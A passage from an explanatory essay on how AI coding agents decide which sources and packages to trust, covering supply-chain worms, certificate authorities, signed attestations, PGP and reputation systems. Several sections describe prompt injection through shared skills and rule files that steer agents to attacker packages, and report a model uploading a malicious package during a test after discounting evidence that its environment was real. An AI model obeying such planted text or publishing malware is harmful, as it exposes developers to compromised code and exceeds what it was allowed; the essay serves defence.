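The program would probably let the substitute package through. The package passes all seven tests if the stranger registered it on PyPI more than a month ago under a distinctive name and nobody has reported a flaw in it. The program can confirm that the agent is installing the package it intended to, but it can't detect that a false comment led the agent to choose the wrong one.

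The study had no human comparison group, so its results do not show that agents are worse than people at this task. They do suggest that developers should not assume a stronger model or a reputable harness will do the checking for them.

### From one account to many packages

In these scenarios, the agent could have noticed something wrong with the name, the source or the version number. A hijacked package may show none of these signs because the attacker releases a new version under the real name on the real registry.

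In November 2025, researchers identified Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread by itself through npm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) relays an estimate from the monitoring company Datadog that it infected 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week between them. A worm of this kind spreads in four steps:

1. A developer installs an infected package, often as a dependency of something else.
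2. Code in the package searches the machine for passwords and access tokens.
3. If a token allows publishing, the worm releases infected versions of the packages that the developer maintains.
4. Projects that accept new versions automatically install them, and some of their developers maintain packages too.

None of the developers in this chain did anything dishonest, and the registry's guarantee held, since each file came from an account with the right to publish it. Signatures would not have helped either if whoever stole the account could also sign files in the owner's name.

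A chain can also start with text from someone who has no publishing rights. In December 2024, an attacker proposed a documentation change to Ultralytics, an image-recognition library with 8.9 million downloads a month. The proposal exploited the project's automated build process, which then released versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. In the case of Cline, a coding agent, text in a public issue (a kind of bug report that anyone can file) reached a released package through another AI agent, which sorted the project's issues. In both cases, people who installed the package were exposed to text they had never seen.

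In 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours. One defense against such attacks is to wait before installing new releases. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, according to GitHub. It makes an exception for security fixes. The package manager pnpm introduced a 24-hour delay in April, according to Robert, who writes a technical blog.

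A three-day wait would have given LiteLLM's users time to hear about the problem. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, and an attacker can write code that stays inactive for the first week. npm is also starting to restrict access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, which should make a stolen token less useful to a worm.

### Skills and rule files

Agents have their own registries. A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A rule file contains instructions for how a coding agent should work on a project, such as which tools to use and how to format code. Developers share both on public marketplaces, so a stranger's text can become part of an agent's instructions.

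A malicious skill differs from a malicious comment because the user installed the skill for the agent to follow, whereas a harness can tell the model to treat a web page as outside material. A package's code may also have no effect until an application loads it, but a skill influences the agent as soon as the agent reads it.

The security firm Snyk has reported on malicious skills, and Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment on them by Qu and colleagues. Strong defences stopped every attempt when the researchers gave coding agents explicit malicious instructions, but the same harmful code got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when they hid it in a skill's documentation as an example for the agent to reuse.

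Rule files can also lead an agent to a malicious package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text added to shared rule files can make agents replace a well-known Python package with one of the attacker's choice. A language model rewrote the text until it worked on a test agent. The text often worked on other agents too, in experiments covering 8 agent frameworks and 13 models. Existing detectors either missed most of the altered files or flagged too many harmless ones.

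The attacker in this scenario uploads a rule file to a marketplace and a package to PyPI. Each host may accurately report which account made the upload, but neither can tell that the two uploads are connected. A pre-install check has a better chance of catching the attack, since it examines the package regardless of why the agent chose it. It could flag a package that is very new or has a name closely resembling that of a popular one.

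### Agents that publish

Agents can upload packages as well as install them. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given it internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the model discounted evidence that its environment was real.

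A registry that requires only an email address cannot easily distinguish a model's upload from a person's. Someone who installed the package would have learned which account published it, but not that the contributor was a model.

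## What certificates and signatures prove

An email address is weak evidence of who uploaded a package, but websites have to meet a stricter standard. When the agent in the web-shop example fetches the manual page, its harness first checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. Certificates depend on transitive trust, and their designers specified when that trust may pass from one party to the next.

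### Checking a web certificate

The owner of a digital signature key signs a text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Readers also need to know whose public key they have, so certificate authorities check who controls a domain and then issue a certificate for its key.

The developer's machine cannot store a key for every site, so it stores a list of root certificates, which usually came with the operating system or browser. A typical chain has three certificates. The first is a root certificate on that list, which belongs to a certificate authority. The root's key signed an intermediate certificate, which the authority uses for routine signing, and the intermediate's key signed the certificate for the manual's site.

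Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the internet standard for checking such a chain. The software starts with the root's name and key, which it trusts because they arrived by a separate, reliable route. It then works down the chain and confirms that each certificate meets these conditions:

1. The key from the certificate above verifies the signature.
2. The current date falls within the certificate's validity period.
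3. The issuer has not revoked the certificate.
4. The issuer named in it is the holder of the certificate above.
5. Its own names fall within any limits set higher up the chain.
6. If another certificate follows, this one allows its holder to issue certificates, and the chain is not too long.

Finally, the software checks that the last certificate covers the domain it asked for and that the server holds the matching private key.

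The standard gives authorities several ways to limit the trust they pass on:

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Authority flag | Only a certificate with this flag can vouch for other certificates |
| Path length | Caps the number of further intermediates; at zero, the holder can certify sites but cannot appoint other issuers |
| Name constraints | Confine every certificate further down to certain names, such as example.com and its subdomains |
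| Key purpose | Restricts a key to uses such as identifying a web server or signing software |
| Expiry and revocation | End the trust on a set date, or earlier if the issuer withdraws it |

The authority flag enforces Jøsang's distinction between trusting someone to do something and trusting them to recommend others. The manual's certificate lacks the flag, so the maintainers can use it to identify their own site but not to certify anyone else's. Without this rule, the owner of any small website could issue a valid certificate for a bank's website.

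Delegation in this system is therefore explicit, can be limited in scope, and can end. The manual's maintainers have made no such delegation to the stranger who commented.

Some of the limits are optional, however. If an authority's certificate sets no maximum path length, the chain below it can be any length, and if nobody sets name constraints, the authority can certify any name. Cooper allows software to impose its own limits on a root, but in 2011 browsers generally accepted any trusted authority's certificate for any site.

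### What one bad issuer did

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the issuing servers on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem.

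The certificate authority DigiNotar failed to revoke a fraudulent certificate that covered Google's subdomains. For weeks, an attacker used it to pose as Google and intercept people's traffic. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address.

The victims' browsers accepted the false Google certificate because DigiNotar was one of about 600 authorities the browsers trusted, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The victims had not chosen DigiNotar, and Google had not asked it for a certificate. Any of the 600 could certify any site, so a breach at any one of them put every site at risk. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would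 be about 45%. DigiNotar had passed yearly audits, although investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software.

Nobody could revoke all of DigiNotar's false certificates individually, because no full list existed. Investigators identified 531, but the intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and altered the logs stored on them. Some false certificates might also have been indistinguishable from real ones. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, including the certificates of its legitimate customers.

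Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) adds that DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the false certificates, even though some were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the Dutch government, because the government's security team believed the attack had not affected them. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption. For a few days, Mozilla's users had depended on the government's mistaken assurance about DigiNotar's certificates.

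Withdrawing trust from a large authority is harder. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011. ENISA suggests that an authority this large may be too big to fail, because removing it would have serious consequences worldwide. Mozilla kept Comodo on its list, noting that the company had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Developers face a similar problem with writable sources, because an agent would struggle without GitHub but could easily do without one small wiki.

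### From prevention to public detection

Before DigiNotar's breach became public, Google had no reliable way to learn that someone else had obtained a certificate in its name. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed a system of public logs that would let domain owners find out:

1. An authority submits each certificate it issues to a public log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
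3. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, and browsers reject certificates that lack one.
4. Domain owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates that nobody ordered.

Readers do not have to trust a certificate log's operator. The operator publishes a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes, and can prove that the latest version still contains everything in an earlier one. For a log of a billion certificates, that proof needs at most 31 hashes. If the operator shows different logs to different people, those people can find out by comparing the hashes they were given.

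Certificate Transparency logs make it difficult to use a false certificate in secret, but they do not prevent an authority from issuing one. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Firefox has required it since version 135.

Public logs help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them. The company runs transparency logs itself, yet it learned of the certificates from outsiders. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare admitting that its alerts had missed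 certificates for numerical addresses and that it had not filtered alerts well enough.

Domain owners are good monitors because they know which certificates they ordered. The usual package's maintainers could similarly judge the stranger's comment, since they know whether they have abandoned their package. But they have no log to check for claims about it on other projects' sites.

### Three claims that a padlock can blur

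A successful certificate check shows that the page came from a server that controls the manual's domain and that nobody altered it on the way. This applies equally to the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's comment, because the certificate identifies the domain and the encrypted connection carries the whole page.

People often treat this as evidence for two further claims, about who wrote a text and whether it is true:

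| Claim | What would support it | Does the manual's certificate support it for the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| This host sent it | A valid certificate for the domain | Yes |
| This author wrote it | The author's signature, or the host's account records | No |
| This statement is correct | Evidence about the packages, such as recent releases | No |

A valid certificate does not prove that a site's owner wrote its content. A hacked university site, for example, can send drug advertisements while its certificate is still valid. A named expert can also sign a statement that turns out to be wrong, so a valid signature does not prove that the statement is true.

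Knowing which host sent a text is less useful when the text comes through an intermediary. If an agent gets a library's documentation through Context7, the certificate shows that Context7 sent it. The agent has to rely on Context7's own records to know that the text came from the library's maintainers.

### How a package gets an attestation

Software developers have gone further than most websites in recording where individual files come from. An attestation is a signed statement that a file was produced by a named party or build process. Until recently, signing a package meant guarding a private key for years, and most teams decided against signing at all, according to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026). The software company describes a newer method, keyless signing, which uses a public service called Sigstore. For a package on npm, the process works roughly as follows:

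1. The project's source code is on GitHub, and an automated workflow there builds the package.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and ties a new signing key to that workflow.
4. The workflow signs a statement that names the package, the repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow.
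5. A public, append-only log records the signature, and the workflow discards the key.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token for the upload. The package's owner tells the registry in advance which workflow may publish, and the registry accepts that workflow's token instead of a stored password. A worm that searches developers' machines for publishing passwords would not find one for a package published this way.

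An attestation links a package to public source code, a link npm has never required. An attacker who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name cannot produce an attestation from the real project's repository, but the installer has to know which repository to expect. The owner of the substitute in the web-shop example can get a valid attestation from the substitute's own repository, and an agent that checks only for a valid attestation will accept the substitute.

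### Malware with valid attestations

In May 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). Every malicious version carried a valid attestation. The malware, a worm, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

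SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this happened. SLSA is a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone could, and a misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code left altered files in a cache of files that several workflows share. When the genuine release workflow later loaded the altered files, the attacker's code took the workflow's identity token and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

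The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have found no mismatch.

Some reports credited the packages with SLSA's build level 3, but the SLSA project points out that npm's standard attestations reach only level 2. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record of it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing keys, a requirement that would have blocked the attack's route through the shared cache. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation fits the steps of the attack.

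In a second case, on 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that at least 32 packages were then published with valid attestations. Even a perfectly isolated build service would have produced malicious packages, because the source code was already malicious.

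SLSA has a separate set of checks for this problem. A project can publish signed evidence of how each code change entered the repository, including whether anyone reviewed it, and users can refuse packages that lack this evidence. An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. That could have exposed the TanStack packages, because their contents came partly from the poisoned cache. It would have found no difference in the Red Hat packages if the malicious code was in the source used for both builds.

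TanStack could have used a simpler alarm that flags releases from failed workflow runs. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because the project's tests found a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish them. SLSA estimates that this monitoring would have caught the attack within minutes. Like Certificate Transparency, it would have limited the damage instead of preventing the attack.

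### Content credentials

Content credentials apply similar methods to photographs, video and other media. They are signed records, usually in the C2PA format, of how somebody made a file and what has happened to it since. In an example from *Trust Spanning Protocol (TSP)* (Chu, 2025), Alice takes a photograph with a camera that attaches a credential. Her friend Bob turns the photograph into a short video with an AI tool and adds a second credential describing his changes.

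The camera's credential depends on the manufacturer's certificate. Alice has to claim separately, with her own identifier, that she is the photographer. Software can keep a list of trusted camera makers, but Chu argues that no list could cover every artist. Neither signature shows whether the scene was staged.

### Certificates for agents

Much of the current work on AI agents and certificates aims to identify the agent. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed "passports" that let a service tell which agent took an action and whether it had permission. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif is affiliated with a security company, and the proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing.

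Red Hat uses keyless signing for agent cards, the documents agents use to introduce themselves to one another. The signature shows which workflow produced a card, but Red Hat acknowledges that it does not prove the agent has the skills the card lists.

These systems could help the manual's maintainers decide which agents to admit, or help investigators identify which agent installed the substitute. If tool servers signed their messages, an agent could also confirm that an answer came from the documentation service it had called. But none of this would identify who wrote the comment, so an agent with verified credentials can still believe a comment from a stranger.

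### What signing by contributors would take

In principle, everyone who writes on a site could sign their own text. Each contributor would need a key. Keyless signing could tie that key to an existing login, so nobody would have to store a private key for years. The signature would have to cover the exact words. On a wiki, where one paragraph may have a dozen authors, people would have to sign individual edits, because the next change would invalidate a signature on the whole page.

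The host would then have to publish the signatures, and the harness would have to check them and mark for the model which passages they cover. The harness would have to check the signatures before converting or summarising the page, because either step changes the words.

Even with all this in place, the stranger could sign the false comment like anyone else. The agent would learn only that the comment was signed with a certain key, which is useful only if the agent already knows something about the key's owner. Contributors could sign one another's keys, as users of the encryption program PGP do, but the agent would still have to decide whose recommendations to trust.

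The largest drawback may be the loss of anonymity. Signing with a real name would discourage an employee from pointing out a flaw in their company's product, or someone under a repressive government from correcting an encyclopedia. The Iranian victims of the DigiNotar attack had good reason to fear being identified. A public log that nobody can erase makes certificates safer, but it would also make a careless comment permanent.

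Contributors could sign under pseudonyms instead. Readers could then see that several comments came from the same person but not who that person was, although a long enough trail of comments might reveal it. Pseudonyms also bring back Christianson's problem of the cheat who returns under another name, because a new key is very easy to create.

The manual page's maintainers could take the much smaller step of signing only their own text. The agent could then treat everything else on the page as coming from someone the maintainers have not vouched for. Commenters would not need keys and could stay anonymous, but agents might ignore outsiders' corrections too.

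## Webs of trust and reputation scores

A signed comment is more useful if the reader can learn something about the signer, for example by asking people who already know them. PGP, an encryption program from the early 1990s, formalized this as the web of trust, in which users sign one another's keys and decide for themselves whose signatures to rely on. Later systems collect ratings from everyone in a network and calculate a score for each member. An agent could use either method to decide how seriously to take the stranger who commented on the database manual.

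### How PGP checks a key

GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, records two judgements for each key. Validity is how sure the user can be that the key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is how much the user relies on that person to check other people's keys before signing them. Alice can be certain a key is Ben's and still think he signs keys carelessly. She sets her trust in him to unknown, none, marginal or full, and the setting stays private.

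By default, according to GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, a key is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Alice has signed it, or one person she trusts fully has signed it, or three people she trusts marginally have. The signers' own keys must be valid.
2. The path of signatures from Alice's key to this one is at most five steps long.

Suppose Alice has met Ben, Chloe and Dan and signed their keys. All three have signed Fay's key, only Ben has signed Gus's, and only Fay has signed Hal's.

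| Alice's trust in the owners | Fay's key | Gus's key | Hal's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Chloe marginal, Fay full | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Ben, Chloe and Dan marginal | Valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| Ben, Chloe and Dan marginal, Fay full | Valid | Not valid | Valid |
| Ben full | Valid | Valid | Not valid |

In the first row, Alice trusts Fay fully but cannot use Fay's signature, because two marginal signatures are not enough to show that the key is Fay's. In the last row, Fay's key is valid but Hal's is not, because Alice has never said she trusts Fay to check keys. Validity can spread along a chain of signatures, but Alice has to grant owner trust to each person in the chain herself.

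The rule also makes fake accounts nearly useless. Mallory could invent a thousand people and have them all sign a false key in Bob's name. But *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) points out that these signatures would count only if Alice had marked the invented people as trusted, which she is unlikely to do for strangers.

### Why the web of trust stayed small

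Ulrich's team downloaded the public database of keys in December 2009. It held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had given or received a signature. The largest group in which every key could reach every other through signatures had about 45,000 keys. Even in that group, no key could reach more than 40,100 others within five steps, and about a third of the keys had signed fewer than three others. The real situation was probably worse, because the database does not record whom each user trusts.

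According to GnuPG's wiki, most people do not want to maintain a list of whom they trust to check keys, and without one GnuPG accepts only the keys they have signed themselves. Those who do keep a list tend to include only people they know, so the web of trust extends just one step beyond their acquaintances. A reader's comment under *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) quotes an earlier report that Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, considered the web of trust "inherently broken", partly because signatures reveal who met whom and when.

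Webs of trust have lasted longer where an organisation manages them. Volunteers around the world build the Debian operating system, and the project needs to know which of them may upload software. Wolf and González Quiroga explain in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* that a fully decentralised web was not enough for this, so Debian uses a curated one.

### When anyone could sign anyone's key

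PGP users found one another's keys through keyservers, public directories that copied entries from each other. In the early 1990s, the designers worried that a government might force an operator to replace someone's key, so they decided that keyservers could add information but never delete it. If one server lost or changed an entry, the others would restore it.

Anyone could also attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the owner could not remove it. In the last week of June 2019, somebody attacked two well-known contributors to the PGP community, Hansen and Gillmor, by flooding their keys with signatures. Hansen reports almost 150,000 in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, and Gillmor reports about 55,000 in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*.

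The signatures made the real keys too large for GnuPG to handle, though they did not trick anyone into accepting a false key. Checking one piece of software that Gillmor had signed took 145 seconds of processor time instead of the usual well under a second. Hansen warned that an attacker could do the same to the key of a company that distributes Linux software. Administrators who refreshed their copy of the key would then be unable to verify or install updates.

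People had known about this weakness for more than ten years. But few programmers understood the keyserver software, nobody maintained it, and no central body could make the operators change it. The network was also designed to prevent deletion, so fixing the problem meant abandoning one of its main goals.

GnuPG's developers fixed their own program instead. On 9 July, Koch (2019) announced in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* that the new version ignores all signatures from keyservers unless the user changes a setting. In a note preserved in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, Koch admits that this change makes keyservers unusable for fetching web-of-trust keys. A replacement keyserver leaves out other people's signatures.

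The keyservers were an early example of a writable source that programs relied on too heavily. Their users knew that an entry might be false and had a careful method for checking it, but they had not prepared for a stranger who added so much material that the check stopped working. The fix had the same drawback as blocking user-generated content, because it discarded the honest signatures along with the false ones. A reader of Hansen's account mentions the alternative of distributing only signatures that the key's owner has approved.

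### EigenTrust

PGP users have to judge each signer by hand. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to automate the judgement for file-sharing networks, where many users uploaded fake files. Each member, or peer, counts its good and bad downloads from every other peer:

Rating of *j* by *i* = good downloads − bad downloads

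EigenTrust changes negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total that peer *i* has given. The result, *c*(*i*, *j*), is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to peer *j*. Because the shares add up to 1, a dishonest peer cannot gain influence by giving very large ratings. But a peer with a bad record looks the same as one that nobody has tried.

The algorithm then repeats this calculation, which resembles TrustRank's, for every peer until the scores stop changing:

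New score of *j* = (1 − *a*) × the sum, over all peers *i*, of (*i*'s score × *c*(*i*, *j*)) + *a* × *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) is a starting share that goes only to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much trust returns to them in each round. In a simulation of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose a network has one pre-trusted peer, one honest peer and two liars, and *a* is 0.2. The first two peers rate each other highly, and the two liars also rate each other highly. The liars score 0 because no trust reaches them from outside. If one liar then fools the honest peer into giving it half of its trust, the liars' combined score rises to 0.47 of the network's total, because they pass on what they receive only to each other. Adding more liars would not increase this combined score, but fooling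 another honest peer could.

Kamvar and his co-authors tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40% of peers were malicious and cooperated with one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without it and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest peers who passed on bad files by mistake.

Malicious peers did better when they sometimes behaved well. When about a quarter of the network was malicious and the attackers supplied good files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Attackers could also divide the work. Some supplied only good files and used the reputation they earned to recommend others, who supplied only fakes. This way, they had to upload about 400 good files to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 if each attacker mixed good files with bad.

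This strategy works because EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. In Jøsang's terms, it treats functional trust as referral trust, whereas PGP keeps the two separate.

The researchers also note that EigenTrust does not stop an attacker who sends a virus in every hundredth upload and the correct file otherwise. They considered this acceptable for a network that mostly shared music and video, but it would not be for a package registry, where one bad file can be enough to steal a developer's passwords.

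### Advogato's limit on false accounts

Advogato was a website for free-software developers that launched in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used these certificates to decide who could post articles. Its creator, Levien, describes the method in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004).

The method models trust as a flow that starts at the seed, a trusted account or group of accounts that the operator chooses. Each account has a capacity that falls with its distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives the site's capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for the next two levels and 50 for the level after that. The site accepts every account that receives at least one unit of trust. An accepted account uses up one unit and can pass on the rest through its certificates.

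An attacker's accounts can receive trust only from honest members who certify them by mistake. This gives a limit:

False accounts accepted ≤ the sum, over all fooled members, of (the member's capacity − 1)

If an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 200 and two with a capacity of 50, the site will accept at most 199 + 49 + 49 = 297 false accounts, even if the attacker creates a million.

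Ruderman found that an attacker can weaken this guarantee by adding certificates, because capacity depends on distance from the seed and new certificates can shorten that distance. In one example, the attacker fools a member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1, which should limit the attacker to 399 false accounts. But the attacker can use an account that the first member certified to certify the 400 others, which brings them closer to the seed and raises their capacities to 25. The limit then rises to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999. The attacker might get fewer, because enough trust would still have to reach those members through the people who certified them. Matt Brubeck objects, in a reply to Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, that the argument depends on one reading of what the attacker can do.

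Levien reports that the site had over 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or abuse, and calls this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. The site may also have attracted few attackers because it was small and meant for programmers. Its members did make mistakes. When someone registered as "rms", the initials the free-software leader Richard Stallman is known by, 288 members certified the account as a Master. One of them was fairly sure the account was fake but certified it anyway, reasoning that Stallman deserved the credit.

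Advogato's guarantee limits the number of false accounts but does not keep out any particular one. That protects a vote well, since 297 false members might not matter among thousands. It helps the developer in the web-shop example much less, because the stranger needs only one account to post the comment.

### Many identities, one attacker

In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence by creating many false identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that everyone has similar computing resources, so nobody can run more identities than anyone else.

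Relying on a central authority is also difficult. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority would have to make sure each person gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur does not explain how. *SybilGuard* (2006) considers requiring official identity documents or charging for each account. Either would make an attack harder but might also drive away honest users, and people around the world might not agree on which authority to trust.

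Reputation scores do not solve the problem if they depend only on who has rated whom. Cheng and Friedman proved this in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) for symmetric reputation functions, which would give everyone the same scores if all the members swapped names. The main idea of the proof is simple:

1. An attacker sees that Ben has the highest score in a network.
2. The attacker creates a false account for every member and copies all the ratings between them.
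3. The false network now has exactly the same shape as the real one, so the false Ben must have the same score as the real Ben.
4. The attacker therefore controls an account with the highest score, without having fooled anyone.

A method can avoid this trap by sending trust only from a chosen account that the attacker does not control. The false network may contain a copy of that account, but no trust starts from the copy. Cheng and Friedman showed that some flow-based methods of this kind resist Sybil attacks. EigenTrust and Advogato both need such a starting point. Kamvar's team found that without pre-trusted peers, a group of liars could greatly raise its own scores.

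Any workable scheme must therefore assume that someone has chosen an honest starting point by other means. It must also assume that honest members rarely vouch for false ones, because an attacker can gain trust only through such mistakes. An agent could start from people its developer already relies on, such as the maintainers of the web shop's existing packages. The stranger with a free account would then begin with no reputation, no matter how many other accounts praised the comment.

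### Scoring every word of a wiki

EigenTrust and Advogato score people, but a wiki page can have hundreds of authors, and a reader needs to know which parts to doubt. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007), the basis of WikiTrust, addresses this problem. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when editors quickly undo them. The system doesn't need explicit ratings, and it gives more weight to approval from editors with a high reputation.

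The researchers applied the method to the entire French and Italian Wikipedias, which then had about 690,000 pages and 5.6 million revisions combined. Changes by low-reputation authors were more likely than average to be rated poor by human judges and to be undone later by other editors.

A second paper, *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (2008), extended the scores to individual words. A new word starts with a score based on its author's reputation. The score rises as reputable editors revise the page and leave the word in place. WikiTrust showed these scores as background colours, from orange for text with low scores to white for text that many editors had left alone. In a test on 1,000 English articles, words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted. Such a word had a 33% chance of disappearing in the next revision, compared with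 1.9% for words in general.

Colouring each word can show that one sentence is less trusted than the text around it, which a score for the whole page cannot. If a stranger adds a false sentence to a paragraph that experts wrote years ago, the paragraph stays white and the new sentence appears in orange. A harness could pass similar marks to an agent, which could then rely on the old text and check the new sentence elsewhere.

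However, false text can also survive on a wiki. Zhemao's hoaxes would have turned white, and her extra accounts could have sped this up by editing the same pages and leaving her text in place. The method also gives an expert's first correction as little trust as a vandal's first edit.

WikiTrust would work less well on the comment under the database manual. Wiki editors can change any sentence they read, so leaving one unchanged is a weak form of approval. Visitors to the manual cannot edit one another's comments, and a comment may have stayed up for nine years only because no moderator looked at it.

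### Shared audits and vouching

Programmers have revived some of these ideas because they use more packages than they can check alone. Cargo-vet, a tool from Mozilla for the Rust programming language, records which versions of a package somebody on the team has reviewed and what the review covered. A team can also import reviews from organisations it chooses, such as Google. It gets only the reviews that those organisations did themselves, not the ones they imported, so trust extends a single step.

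Crev takes an approach closer to PGP's. Reviewers publish reviews signed with their own keys and state how much they trust other reviewers. The tool follows these statements of trust outward from the user. This covers more packages than importing reviews from a few organisations, but it depends on longer chains of people the user has never met.

Both systems record a judgement about the code itself, which an attestation does not. A reviewer who read the malicious Red Hat packages could have noticed the problem despite the valid signatures. But a review covers one version, and reviewers struggle to keep up with projects that release a new version every week.

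Other tools record which people a project trusts. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch after AI tools had made it easy to send open-source projects large numbers of poor contributions. A project that uses Vouch keeps a list of people its maintainers have approved, and can refuse contributions from everyone else. It can also list people it has rejected, and projects can use one another's lists. Sharing lists saves effort, but a maintainer who approves someone carelessly may let that person into several projects.

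Several groups are also building identity systems for agents. DTI's *What–or whom–do you trust?* lists some of them and reports that Estonia lets agents obtain official digital identities. DTI, a nonprofit that works on transferring personal data between services, argues that users usually need to trust the person or company behind an agent, not the agent itself. An attacker can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, but setting up a thousand companies is harder. DTI runs a registry that checks the companies behind agents, so it has an interest in this argument.

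### Bought stars and inflated downloads

Most people choosing a package look at its GitHub stars or download count and do not consult any of these systems. Anyone with an account can give a star, and every star counts the same, so a star count is about as symmetric as a reputation score can be.

Sellers offer GitHub stars in bulk. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that behaved suspiciously, such as those that did little except give stars. The number of suspected fake stars rose sharply in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that contained malware, and many others promoted AI tools or cryptocurrency projects. Fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months, which is still long enough to spread malware, and after that they did a project more harm than good.

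Download counts can be even easier to fake, because a program can download the same file repeatedly. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless test skill to OpenClaw's skill registry and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. Developers in seven countries then installed it. DTI cites reports that 12% to 20% of the skills in such registries are malicious, so a misleading count could do real damage.

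A GitHub page that an agent fetches may include the number of stars, and Context7's trust scores already take stars and followers into account. The models that Schuster's team tested tended to believe accounts with more followers, but this does not show how much stars affect which packages current agents choose. Ignoring stars and followers would not fully protect an agent, because a registry or search engine may have used popularity to rank the results the agent receives.

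### When identities cost almost nothing

Kamvar's team hoped to prevent Sybil attacks by making each new user solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text. Such puzzles are now a weak barrier. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer showed in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that image-recognition software could solve every picture puzzle they tried from a widely used Google system.

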